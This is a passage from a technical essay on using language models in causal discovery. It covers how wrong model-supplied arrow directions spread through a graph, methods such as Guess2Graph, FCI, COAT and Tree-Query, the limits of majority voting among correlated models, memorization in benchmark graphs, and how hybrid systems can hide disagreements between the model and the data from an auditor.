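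In theory, this considerably increases what data can settle about a causal graph, but practice is well behind. Montagna tested the method only on simulated data. It recovered the causal order of up to 50 variables when the relations were linear. With nonlinear relations, it was tested on at most five variables, and its accuracy fell quickly as variables were added.

A third way needs only one setting, but it requires an assumption about the form of the causal relation. Suppose Y = X + noise, and X and the noise are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any value of X, the possible values of Y cover a range of width 1. In the other direction, the range of X depends on Y. If Y is 1, X could be anything from 0 to 1, but if Y is close to 0 or 2, X can hardly vary. The noise is therefore independent of the supposed cause only if we have the direction right. If the relation is a straight line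 and both X and the noise are bell-shaped, the scatter is equally regular in both directions, so this method can't tell them apart. If the assumed form is wrong, the inferred direction may be wrong too.

Without an experiment, data from another setting or a believable restriction, someone has to use outside knowledge to decide the direction of a causal arrow. That knowledge can come from dates, because an illness in March can't have caused a smoking habit that began in January. It can also come from an expert, but researchers increasingly use a language model instead.

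### A model's opinion where data can't check it

Several hybrid systems use data to find which variables are linked and ask a language model only about the direction of the links. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) does this because even ideal observational data usually leave some links undirected. It also cites evidence that models judge direction well but struggle to tell causation from correlation.

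Dividing the work between data and a language model is sensible, but it often leaves the model to supply the arrows that observational data can't check. An overseer may hear that a system built a ten-arrow graph from 50,000 patient records. If the records settled seven of the arrows and a model supplied the other three, the records provide no support for the direction of those three.

An arrow that can't be checked this way may still be right. In *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ask a model which way each undirected link points, swapping the order of the possible answers. They keep only consistent answers that don't contradict the independence tests or create a loop. Across 13 benchmark datasets, an average of 5.0% of the directions they kept were wrong, compared with 27.1% of those PC inferred from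 colliders. PC made these errors because independence tests on limited data are unreliable.

But that accuracy depended on the variables' names. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the names in a car insurance dataset with those of random animals, colours or atoms, the system's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.65. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. Without a language model, the system also scored 0.65. The improvement had come from the model's knowledge of car insurance, so an overseer who wants to verify its arrows has to verify that knowledge.

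### How one wrong arrow spreads

Suppose that excess weight causes sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Apnoea causes bad sleep, and bad sleep causes stress. The true graph is a chain:

excess weight → apnoea → bad sleep → stress

PC finds the three links but no collider, so it can't direct any of them. Four graphs fit the data, one starting from each variable. A program now asks a language model about the link between bad sleep and stress, and the model answers that stress causes bad sleep. The program then applies the rule from step 5:

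1. It draws the arrow from stress to bad sleep.
2. An arrow from apnoea to bad sleep would now make bad sleep a collider, which the tests have ruled out. The program draws an arrow from bad sleep to apnoea.
3. For the same reason, it draws an arrow from apnoea to excess weight.

One wrong answer has reversed the whole chain. A doctor who trusted this graph would conclude that losing weight can't relieve apnoea. More patient records could not reveal the mistake, because this graph implies the same independencies as the true one. It also looks more complete than the graph a correct answer would have produced. If the model had answered that bad sleep causes stress, the other two links would have stayed undirected, because three of the four possible graphs contain that arrow.

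Asking about every link can reveal some errors. Long, Piché and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts*, weigh a model's answers against the graphs that the data allow. Suppose the model correctly answers that excess weight causes apnoea and that apnoea causes bad sleep, but still claims that stress causes bad sleep. Those answers can't all be right, because they would make bad sleep a collider. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and the four graphs were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities become:

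| Graph | Wrong answers it implies | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| weight → apnoea → bad sleep → stress | 1 | 81% |
| weight ← apnoea → bad sleep → stress | 2 | 9% |
| weight ← apnoea ← bad sleep → stress | 3 | 1% |
| weight ← apnoea ← bad sleep ← stress | 2 | 9% |

The calculation strongly favours the true graph. But if the model gets all three directions wrong, its answers are fully consistent with each other and the calculation favours the reversed chain.

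The method also needs a realistic estimate of the expert's error rate. Long and colleagues had the program stop directing links when the estimated risk of excluding the true graph passed a chosen limit. This worked for simulated experts with a known error rate. One version of GPT-3.5 was often overconfident, so the program underestimated the risk and kept wrong arrows even under a strict limit. That model is now very old, but any model with correlated errors would also violate the assumption that errors are independent.

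Reversing an entire chain is close to the worst case. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) found that its algorithm's first wrong arrow caused little further damage, though the algorithm was designed to contain such errors. In *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) gave five algorithms outside knowledge in which they had falsified 10% of the claims that a link or an arrow exists and 5% of the claims that two variables have no link. As they supplied more of this knowledge, predictions about interventions generally got worse, but for most of the algorithms the decline was gradual.

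### Letting a guess choose the order of tests

The best answer to these worries is to never let a model's guess override a test. The Guess2Graph method (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025, *From Guess2Graph*) does this by using the guess only to decide which tests to run first. Wu and colleagues would allow a language model a similar role.

The order of testing matters because, with limited data, a test can wrongly remove a true link. PC tests each link while holding different combinations of neighbouring variables fixed, and keeps the link only if every test shows a correlation. Suppose each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly removing a true link. With four neighbours there are 16 combinations, so the link survives with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. If two of those neighbours are connected only by false links, removing those links first leaves four combinations and raises the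 probability to 0.95⁴, or 81%. Guess2Graph therefore starts by testing the links that the model predicts are false.

Hiremath and colleagues prove two main results about their stronger version, gPC-Guess:

- As the data grow, the probability of an error in the recovered structure goes to zero, however bad the guesses are. This requires PC's usual assumptions, including no cancellation and no hidden common causes.
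- With limited data, the chance of finding exactly the right set of links rises with the accuracy of the guesses. If the guesses are right at least half the time, the chance is no lower than with a random order of tests. The proof assumes that the model is equally accurate on every pair of variables and that its errors are independent.

The theorem behind the second result compares gPC-Guess with a randomly ordered version of itself, not with ordinary PC. This matters because PC starts with the simplest and most reliable tests, and gPC-Guess gives up that order to use a guess immediately. In simulations with 20 variables and 100 observations, gPC-Guess became the most accurate method only when about 70% of the guesses were right. A more conservative version, PC-Guess, keeps PC's order of tests but improves accuracy by at most 5%.

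On 100 observations of 11 proteins and related molecules in human cells, gPC-Guess's F1 for finding links rose by more than 30 percentage points as simulated guesses went from random to accurate. With guesses from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, it beat the purely statistical methods by roughly 10 points. Guesses worse than random lowered F1 by about 8%. The benefit shrinks with more data because every method then approaches the same answer.

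Methods that impose a guess as a constraint lack this protection. In an example from Hiremath and colleagues, one variable causes three others. Suppose rain causes wet ground, open umbrellas and slow traffic, and an expert wrongly says that rain has no links. PC can then never hold rain fixed in a test, so it can't discover that rain explains why the other three occur together. It links all three to each other and misses every true link, even with unlimited data. Given the same wrong guess, Guess2Graph would test rain's links first, and with enough data they would survive.

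A correct constraint can still cause an error if a program applies it incorrectly. Schubert and colleagues found this fault in widely used versions of PC. For example, if a user tells the program, correctly, that rain has no direct link to careful walking in the records without the sprinkler, two popular software packages delete that link without testing it and then treat the two variables as independent. In step 4 they therefore wrongly treat wet ground as a collider and draw an arrow from careful walking to wet ground. Schubert and colleagues' version postpones the test instead of skipping it.

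Other methods treat the guess as a preference, adding a bonus to the score of any graph that matches it. Hiremath and colleagues argue that this also destroys the guarantee, even with unlimited data. That seems too strong for a wrong guess about whether a link exists, because the evidence grows with the data while a fixed bonus does not. But they are right about direction, because all the graphs in an equivalence class fit the data equally well under the usual scores, so even the smallest bonus determines which one is chosen, however large the sample. Li and Russo let strong statistical evidence overrule a model's arrows, but no such evidence exists for a link that the data leave undirected.

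Guess2Graph avoids this problem because it uses the model's guess only to find links, not to direct them. Given the apnoea data, it would at best return three undirected links, whatever the model guessed. A clinic that wanted arrows could treat apnoea in a random half of its patients and see whether they slept better than the rest. If they did, the clinic could draw the arrow from apnoea to bad sleep. The rule that reversed the whole chain would then correctly add the arrow from bad sleep to stress.

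## Hidden common causes: theory and tests

Treating a random half of its patients would also protect the clinic against hidden common causes, which are unmeasured variables that influence two measured ones. PC assumes there are none. If one exists, an algorithm or a language model may draw an arrow between two variables that have no effect on each other.

Suppose half of a company's staff work nights, but its survey doesn't ask about shifts. Night work causes both stress and bad sleep, which have no effect on each other. U = 1 means night work, X = 1 means stress and Y = 1 means bad sleep. X and Y each equal 1 with probability 0.9 when U = 1, and 0.1 when U = 0. Half the staff are then stressed, and the share who are both stressed and sleeping badly is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. So P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, while P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.18.

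The earlier stress survey gave almost the same figures, 80% and 20%, so a hidden common cause is a third explanation for its results. But changing people's stress wouldn't change their shifts, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is also 0.5.

An overseer who trusted an arrow from stress to bad sleep might approve a programme to eliminate stress. They would expect it to cut the number of bad sleepers per 1,000 staff from 500 to 180, but the number would stay at 500. Moving everyone to day shifts would cut it to 100, but the graph has no variable for shifts.

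### What FCI can and cannot return

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI), which Peter Spirtes and colleagues published in 1995, allows for hidden common causes. Like PC, it uses independence tests to remove links. Its output is a partial ancestral graph, which marks each end of a link separately. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, build on FCI and describe these types of link:

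| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X is a cause of Y, though not necessarily a direct one |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X, but the data don't settle whether X causes Y |
| X o–o Y | The data settle neither end |

From records of stress and sleep alone, FCI can return only X o–o Y, because two variables allow just one independence test. More variables can settle the question. Suppose the survey also records whether people have a demanding manager, which raises stress, and whether they live on a noisy street, which disturbs sleep. People with demanding managers sleep no worse than others, which they would if stress caused bad sleep. People on noisy streets are no more stressed than others, which they would be if bad sleep caused stress. Stress and bad sleep are still correlated, so FCI returns:

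demanding manager o→ stress ↔ bad sleep ←o noisy street

The double-headed arrow is correct, but FCI doesn't identify night work as the hidden cause or show whether there are several. The circles remain because a demanding manager and stress might also share a hidden cause. Because FCI allows for a hidden cause behind every link, more graphs fit the same data, and its results are less specific than PC's.

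Even a one-way arrow from FCI doesn't always exclude a hidden common cause. If stress worsened sleep and night work influenced both, an arrow from stress to bad sleep would be correct, but the raw correlation would exaggerate the effect. Statisticians call an arrow "visible" if the data also exclude a hidden cause behind it. Suppose people with demanding managers sleep worse, but no worse than other equally stressed people. If night work influenced both stress and sleep, stress would be a collider between demanding managers and night work, so demanding managers would still be correlated with bad sleep among equally stressed people. That correlation is absent, so the arrow from stress to bad sleep is visible.

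### Asking a language model what is missing

A language model can suggest names for the hidden common causes that FCI leaves unnamed. In *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024) deleted variables from published causal graphs and asked models to identify them. Models picked the missing variable from a list in the easier tasks, and proposed five candidates of their own for each variable in the harder ones.

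Models did well at proposing mediators, but their results on common causes varied. On a graph of proteins in human cells, scores ranged from 0.10 for Zephyr, a small open model, to 0.95 for GPT-4 and Mixtral. Scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.85 on a patient-monitoring graph and from 0.53 to 0.78 on a car insurance graph. These models are now several generations old. The task was also easier than an overseer's would be, because the models were given the rest of the true graph and told that something was missing.

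Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich's *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) describes a test closer to real use. GPT-4o and Claude worked on a dataset about sleep and health, one proposing causal relations and the other checking them. The checking model confirmed 10 of the 12 relations and listed possible common causes missing from the dataset, including depression, income and the ability to adjust one's work schedule.

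The list is useful because it might lead an employer to think of night shifts. But the model would probably produce the same list for a company where nobody works nights, because its output depends on the variables' names and general knowledge. To find out whether night work is a common cause in this company, someone has to record who works nights. In the invented survey, 90% of night workers sleep badly whether or not they are stressed, so the link between stress and poor sleep disappears once we compare people on the same shift.

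If part of the link remained, the employer couldn't tell whether stress affects sleep or the list is missing another common cause, such as a new baby. A model can keep suggesting causes, but no number of suggestions shows that the list is complete.

A prompt can also lead a model to add hidden variables. In *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024), the instructions for turning a text into a graph tell the model to create hidden variables if some causes seem to be missing. Almost no text gives every cause of an event, so that instruction could apply to nearly any text. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) includes "possible latent confounder" among the answers the model can give to a question about two variables. Another prompt in that paper asks for the hidden variable's numerical mean, which the model must supply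 without any measurements of that variable.

Readers also need to check what a double-headed arrow means. Shaposhnyk and colleagues draw one between sleep duration and stress to show that each may affect the other. In FCI's output, the same symbol means that neither variable affects the other.

### Measuring the suggestions

COAT, the system that Liu and colleagues built, tests a model's suggestions against data. It needs a table of measurements and a text for each case, such as a customer's rating and written review, and works in rounds:

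1. A language model reads a few reviews, grouped by rating, and proposes factors that might matter, with a rule for scoring each one. Sweetness, for example, scores 1 if the customer praises it, −1 if they complain and 0 if they don't mention it.
2. Another model applies these rules to every review, which turns each factor into a column of numbers.
3. FCI or another causal discovery algorithm runs on the table and discards factors that add no information about the rating.
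4. The program finds the group of reviews whose ratings the remaining factors explain worst, and the next round starts with examples from that group.

In a 2026 extension of the paper, Liu and colleagues test whether this helps to detect hidden common causes. One benchmark contains 2,000 artificial apple reviews in which taste and rating share a hidden cause but don't affect each other. When three models read samples and reasoned about the link, they got 30% to 50% of its end marks right. With COAT, they got 80% to 100%. The researchers attribute the difference to prior knowledge, since people normally expect taste to affect a rating. Across five graphs with different structures, the models averaged 43% to 60% by reasoning alone and 68% to 88% with COAT.

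COAT could do this without naming the hidden cause. It recovered other variables from the reviews, juiciness and size, which helped FCI in the same way the managers and streets did in the company survey.

Another test used two marketing experiments with known effects, which the researchers had altered so that a common cause distorted the comparison. In one, mailing customers raised the share who visited a website by 6.09 percentage points, and the distorting variable was whether a customer was new. The language model GLM-4-Plus estimated the effect at 0.18 points when it chose the factors by reasoning alone, and at 5.92 points with COAT. COAT never proposed "new customer" as a factor, but used related factors such as shopping frequency and spending. These were adequate substitutes for estimating the effect, but an overseer couldn't learn from them what the actual common cause was.

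Liu and colleagues prove that COAT will eventually find everything in the texts that helps to predict the rating. The proof assumes that the model always has some chance of proposing a useful factor when one remains, and that its scoring preserves the independencies in the data. The guarantee covers only what is in the texts, so COAT can't find night work if no employee mentions shifts in a written comment.

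*Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Du, Zhao and Hu, 2026) starts from the data instead. An algorithm first infers where hidden variables lie, several language models then produce an agreed list of what those variables might be, and a web search looks for supporting evidence. The data therefore give a reason to think a variable is missing before anyone names it. But web evidence that night work harms sleep in general doesn't show that night work is the hidden variable in a particular company's records.

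### Tree-Query and its panel of experts

Tree-Query, which Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, introduced in January 2026, looks for hidden common causes without any data. For each pair of variables, the program asks whether:

- a backdoor path connects them, meaning a non-causal route such as one through a common cause
- they are independent
- they share a hidden common cause
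- one causes the other, and in which direction

A panel of "experts" answers each question by majority vote. The experts are differently worded prompts to a single base model. One prompt tells the model to reason as a graph theorist, another as a statistician, and another as a subject specialist. Each expert must answer only "Yes" or "No". The statistician's prompt tells the model to analyse statistical significance, although there are no data.

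The program also gives each answer a confidence score. It generates arguments for the opposite answer in three styles, one of which may invent sources, and checks whether the experts change their votes. The score falls whenever the size of the majority changes, even if the majority grows. It measures how stable an answer is, so a wrong answer can still get a high score.

Ding and colleagues present this process as transparent because it logs every question, vote and score. An overseer can see which question led to an arrow, but the logged answers are only "Yes" or "No", with no reasons to check.

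They tested Tree-Query on published causal graphs, and on versions of these graphs in which they hid each common cause and put a double-headed arrow between its effects. The score is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the graph, so lower is better:

| Base model | Direct question, original graphs | Tree-Query, original graphs | Direct question, hidden causes | Tree-Query, hidden causes |
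|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 31.4 | 59.1 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.8 | 33.7 | 62.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5 | 38.9 | 67.8 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-8B | 62.1 | 40.7 | 69.2 | 48.5 |

Tree-Query made far fewer errors than direct questions on both sets of graphs, about 21 fewer. But hiding the common causes added 7.3 to 7.8 errors for Tree-Query and 6.8 to 7.3 for direct questions. Ding and colleagues describe direct questions as unable to detect hidden causes, so if Tree-Query's question about hidden causes worked well, hiding them should have added fewer errors for Tree-Query than for direct questions.

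A case study on diet and weight raises another doubt. Given only those two variables, Tree-Query gave a confidence of 0.98 that diet affects weight and 0.67 that the two share a hidden common cause. Adding "exercise" to the list of variables lowered the second figure to 0.24, and adding "basal metabolic rate" as well lowered it to 0.03. Ding and colleagues conclude that adjusting for these two variables effectively removes the remaining confounding. However, they only added two names to the prompt, without measuring or adjusting for anything, and illness, medication and income could still influence both diet and weight.

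### What the guarantee requires

Ding and colleagues prove that Tree-Query identifies the right relation between two variables with probability at least

1 − M × exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²),

where M is the number of questions, m is the number of experts and α is each expert's error rate. The proof assumes that α is below 0.5 and that the experts' errors are independent. With four questions and five experts who are each wrong 30% of the time, the formula gives 1 − 4 × exp(−0.4) = −1.68. A probability can't be negative, so the guarantee promises nothing. It would take 55 experts to guarantee 95%.

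The bound is loose, and the exact error of a majority vote is lower. Five independent experts return a wrong majority if at least three of them are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163.

If their errors are fully correlated, all five are right or wrong together, so the vote is no better than one expert:

| Size of panel | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, fully correlated errors |
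|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 16.3% | 30% |
| 55 experts | 0.1% | 30% |

Ding and colleagues argue that, for a given pair of variables, the experts' errors are independent because each expert's errors come from its own internal mechanism. But all the experts run on the same network. If its training text rarely connects night work with stress, every expert is likely to miss the connection.

They don't measure the correlation between their experts, but other researchers have measured it between whole models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

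*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) use the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) for the number of independent voters that N voters are worth when their errors have correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.77, five voters are worth 1.2 independent voters, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1.3.

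A majority vote of models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote. Running one model repeatedly helps even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict how people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

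Panels built on one model can still be useful. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that ran on the same model, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. The classifiers made different mistakes because they received different inputs. Tree-Query's experts all receive the same variable names and differ only in their instructions. Giving each expert different evidence, such as separate sets of medical studies, would make the independence assumption more plausible.

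### Common causes in the generated documents

Graphs built from generated documents can have hidden common causes that don't exist in the world. Kameyama and colleagues' method links events according to which documents mention them, so anything that influences what a document mentions can create a link.

Suppose a model writes 100 documents on gold prices from one prompt. Half of the documents follow an outline about political risk, and half follow one about financial markets. A document with the political outline has a 90% chance of mentioning tension in the Taiwan Strait and an independent 90% chance of mentioning gold purchases by central banks. With the financial outline, each chance is 10%. As in the night-work example, about 82% of the documents that mention the tension also mention the purchases, compared with 18% of the rest. A discovery algorithm would link the two events even if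 no document described a connection between them and the model answered "no" when asked if there was one.

Pooling documents from different prompts or sources has a similar effect. If half the documents are about tariffs and half about gold, any two events related to tariffs will tend to appear together. If twenty documents draw on the same newspaper article, they will tend to repeat its events together, including events the article treats as unrelated.

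The topic can also distort links by acting as a filter. A document explaining a rise in gold prices needs at least one cause, so documents that leave out central banks will mention Taiwan more often, just as young patients on the heart attack ward tend to have worse cholesterol. Rival explanations then appear to suppress each other.

Kameyama and colleagues suggest FCI as a future improvement because it allows for hidden causes. It could replace some false arrows with double-headed ones, which indicate a hidden common cause. The hidden cause behind a double-headed arrow between Taiwan and gold purchases would be an outline, but a reader might take the arrow as a claim about a hidden cause in the economy.

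An experiment would be more informative, and it is much easier to run on a language model than in a company or a clinic. A researcher could hold the outline fixed, tell the model to include tension over Taiwan in a random half of the documents, and count how often each half mentions central banks buying gold. If the counts were about the same, the original link probably came from the outline.

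## Benchmark tests: how accurate the graphs are, alone and combined with data

An overseer who can't run an experiment could still check how often language models draw correct graphs. Researchers usually measure this by having a model redraw a graph that experts have published, then counting the arrows that match.

Early results looked excellent. In a 2023 paper subtitled "Opening a New Frontier for Causality", Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan questioned models about one pair of variables at a time. Several later studies suggested that models given only variable names could outperform statistical algorithms that used data.

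Most of these studies used bnlearn, a public collection of graphs, many of them decades old. One of its graphs, Asia, has eight variables, including a trip to Asia, smoking, tuberculosis, lung cancer and shortness of breath. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.93 on it using breadth-first search. But Asia predates the web, so GPT-4's training text probably contained the graph. In 2025, Srivastava, Sharma and colleagues argued that such scores are weak evidence of how a model would do on a new scientific problem.

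### Three tests for memorization

Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset and part of its graph, and asked for the rest. They did this in three ways:

- The prompt gives some of the variables, and the model must list the others.
- The prompt gives all the variables and some of the arrows, and the model must list the remaining arrows.
- The prompt gives a piece of the graph, and the model must supply the missing variables and arrows.

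The share of the graph in the prompt ranged from none to 75%. These are the F1 scores for the first two tests when the prompt gave none of the items the model had to list:

| Graph | Number of variables | Listing the variables | Listing the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 20 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
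| Alarm | 37 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Four newer expert graphs | 11 to 63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The perfect scores for arrows are weaker evidence of memorization than they seem. Cancer's variables include smoking, pollution and lung cancer, and anyone with a little medical knowledge could draw its four arrows. Alarm, a network for monitoring hospital patients, provides stronger evidence. GPT-4 must have memorized its 37 variables, because medical knowledge would not let someone list them from the name "Alarm". But when the prompt supplied all 37, the model scored only 0.49 on the arrows, so it had memorized the variables much better than the graph.

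Single scores in these tests are also unreliable. On the Child benchmark, GPT-4 listed the variables perfectly with no hints, but its F1 fell to 0.11 when the prompt revealed a quarter of them.

The four newer graphs, which cover Alzheimer's disease, the effects of COVID-19 on the lungs, its wider complications, and bus delays in Sweden, all appeared after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. GPT-4 scored 0.00 on their arrows even when the prompt included 75% of them. But it scored 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph with breadth-first search, so the zero can't be a measure of how much information the model has about the disease. GPT-4 probably scored zero because the prompt required it to recall a graph by name, and it had memorized none under that name. The zeros are therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized these graphs, but the contrast between 1.00 and 0.00 exaggerates how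 far accuracy falls on unfamiliar ones.

The accuracy tests are a better guide. This table gives F1 scores for two ways of questioning GPT-4, for the PC algorithm on simulated data, and for a hybrid system that combines PC with breadth-first search:

| Graph | Variables | Pair by pair | Breadth-first search | PC | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
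| COVID-19, lungs | 11 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Swedish buses | 11 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | not run | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On the largest graph, breadth-first search found about 4% of the 138 true arrows. PC did no better, which suggests that the graph itself is difficult.

Memorization can't account for the whole drop from 0.93. The newer graphs concern harder questions, on which experts disagree, and one graph is eight times the size of the Asia graph. Srivastava and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released after the graphs were public, and it scored similarly to GPT-4. They suggest that the graphs appear too rarely in training text for a model to memorize them, though the graphs may also simply be hard.

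### Tests that point the other way

Two other groups tested for memorization and concluded that their models were reasoning. In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) describe a hybrid system from the company Causify AI that uses GPT-5.2. They asked the model to complete a distinctive sentence from the paper behind each benchmark, and to name the paper from the list of variables. It failed both tests, so it probably had not memorized the papers word for word, but a model can retain a fact without its source.

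Their next test used a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables. When they replaced descriptions such as "Reactor Temperature" with neutral labels such as X1, the system's F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. They took this as a sign that the model reasons from the descriptions. However, the model might also need the descriptions to recall the plant from memory, so removing them would disable both recall and reasoning. The test rules out only that the model had memorized the graph with neutral labels, as printed in the benchmark's paper.

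In their most informative test, they changed the wording but kept the meaning. When they replaced the names of six environmental variables with neutral labels and reworded the descriptions, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79. Scores also held up on most of their data from computer networks, but fell from 0.61 to 0.49 on one dataset. A model that had memorized only the exact wording would have failed this test. The test can't rule out memory of the meaning, but that is hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of the subject, which an overseer would want the model to have.

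Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3 draw a whole graph in one reply, a method they call PromptBN. They then gave it only the variables' names, only their descriptions, or both in a shuffled order. They counted the changes needed to correct each graph, ignoring directions that observational data can't settle:

| Graph | Full information | Names only | Descriptions only | Shuffled |
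|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance | 35.6 | 41.3 | 44.3 | 37.4 |
| Alarm | 41.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 76.8 | 118.7 | 119.8 | 97.8 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that had memorized the graph wouldn't need the missing information. But a model that had only partly memorized it would also do worse with fewer cues, and the original variable names are the most likely cue. On Alarm, removing the descriptions made almost no difference. Shuffling the list rules out only memorization that depends on its order.

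Three recently published graphs provide better evidence. On these, PromptBN, which asked o3 for the whole graph, made 15 to 45 errors, while questioning a model about one pair of variables at a time led to 37 to 83. But the PC algorithm, using only 100 records, made fewer errors than PromptBN on two of the three graphs.

Zhang and colleagues also ran PromptBN with nine models, and all of them drew Asia without an error. On Alarm, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14 errors, the older GPT-4o made 32, and o3-pro made 45. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular graph. The test can't show whether Gemini's lead came from better medical knowledge or a better memory of Alarm.

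Famous graphs are hard to disguise. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou renamed the variables in 26 published graphs, then asked Claude Opus 4.5 how easily it could identify each graph. The model rated Alarm 9 out of 10 for ease of identification, partly because of its 37 variables. For well-known graphs, it also matched the new names to the originals.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, which drew the graphs, don't seem to have been more accurate on the recognizable ones. In the published figures, the 11 graphs rated 7 or higher have an average F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the other 15. The recognizable graphs are larger on average, which could hide a benefit from memory.

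An arrow that a model has memorized can be as correct as one it infers, so memorization does no harm when a clinic asks about a well-studied drug. It becomes a problem when people use a model's score on the Asia benchmark graph to judge how accurate it will be on an unpublished graph.

### Graphs drawn from real papers

An overseer may also want a graph of the argument in a long document. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can draw one, using ReCITE, a benchmark of 292 academic papers that each centre on one causal diagram. They removed the diagram, gave a model the text and the number of variables to use, and compared its graph with the original. The average diagram has 25 variables and 37 arrows. Another language model judged which variables matched, because the wording could differ.

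Of the ten models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.535, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.510 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.501. Claude scored 0.551 when given the variables' names, which allowed exact scoring without a judge, so finding the variables was not the main difficulty.

The models seldom got a direction wrong. Between 85% and 90% of their arrows had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the diagram. A paper about livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains names sunshine, rainfall and arable land as basic conditions for farming, and its diagram has an arrow from each to grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its chain of thought but left it out of the graph. It included arable land but connected it to cash crops.

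Saklad and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak causal reasoning, and the Qinba example supports that explanation. The scores are also low because a long paper supports many more arrows than its diagram can show, and the model has to guess which ones the researchers chose. An F1 of 0.535 therefore understates how well the model's arrows reflect the text.

The missing arrows are a bigger problem for an audit. Claude's graphs captured only about 30% of the diagrams' arrows, even though the score gave more weight to important ones. A reader who checked each of Claude's arrows against the paper would approve most of them and could easily finish without noticing that most of the diagram was missing.

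### When the data can't overrule the model

Hybrid systems usually score higher than either a language model or an algorithm alone. They differ in how they handle disagreements between the two, which matters as much for an audit as the score does.

In Srivastava and colleagues' hybrid, GPT-4 first draws a graph by breadth-first search. PC then tests every link, but it cannot remove one that GPT-4 proposed, even if the data show that the two variables are independent. PC also keeps GPT-4's directions and directs only the remaining links.

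The experts' graph of COVID-19 in the lungs has 20 arrows. Judging from the published scores, GPT-4 alone drew about 10 arrows, 9 of them correct, and the hybrid drew about 25, 16 of them correct. F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hybrid found more of the true arrows, although wrong arrows also rose from 1 to 9. On the Alzheimer's graph, GPT-4 drew about 13 arrows, including 4 wrong ones that no amount of data could have removed.

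In the finished graph, a protected arrow looks the same whether the data supported it or contradicted it, so PC's test can't expose a mistake in it. The method raises F1 but makes the graph harder to check. Guess2Graph avoids this by using the model's guesses only to choose the order of the tests. Srivastava and colleagues could keep their method and print each protected arrow's test result beside it. This would show the overseer where the model and the data disagree, without changing the accuracy.

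The Swedish bus scores are hard to reconcile with this procedure. The hybrid should have kept all of GPT-4's links, but the scores imply that GPT-4 alone drew about 16 arrows and the hybrid about 11.

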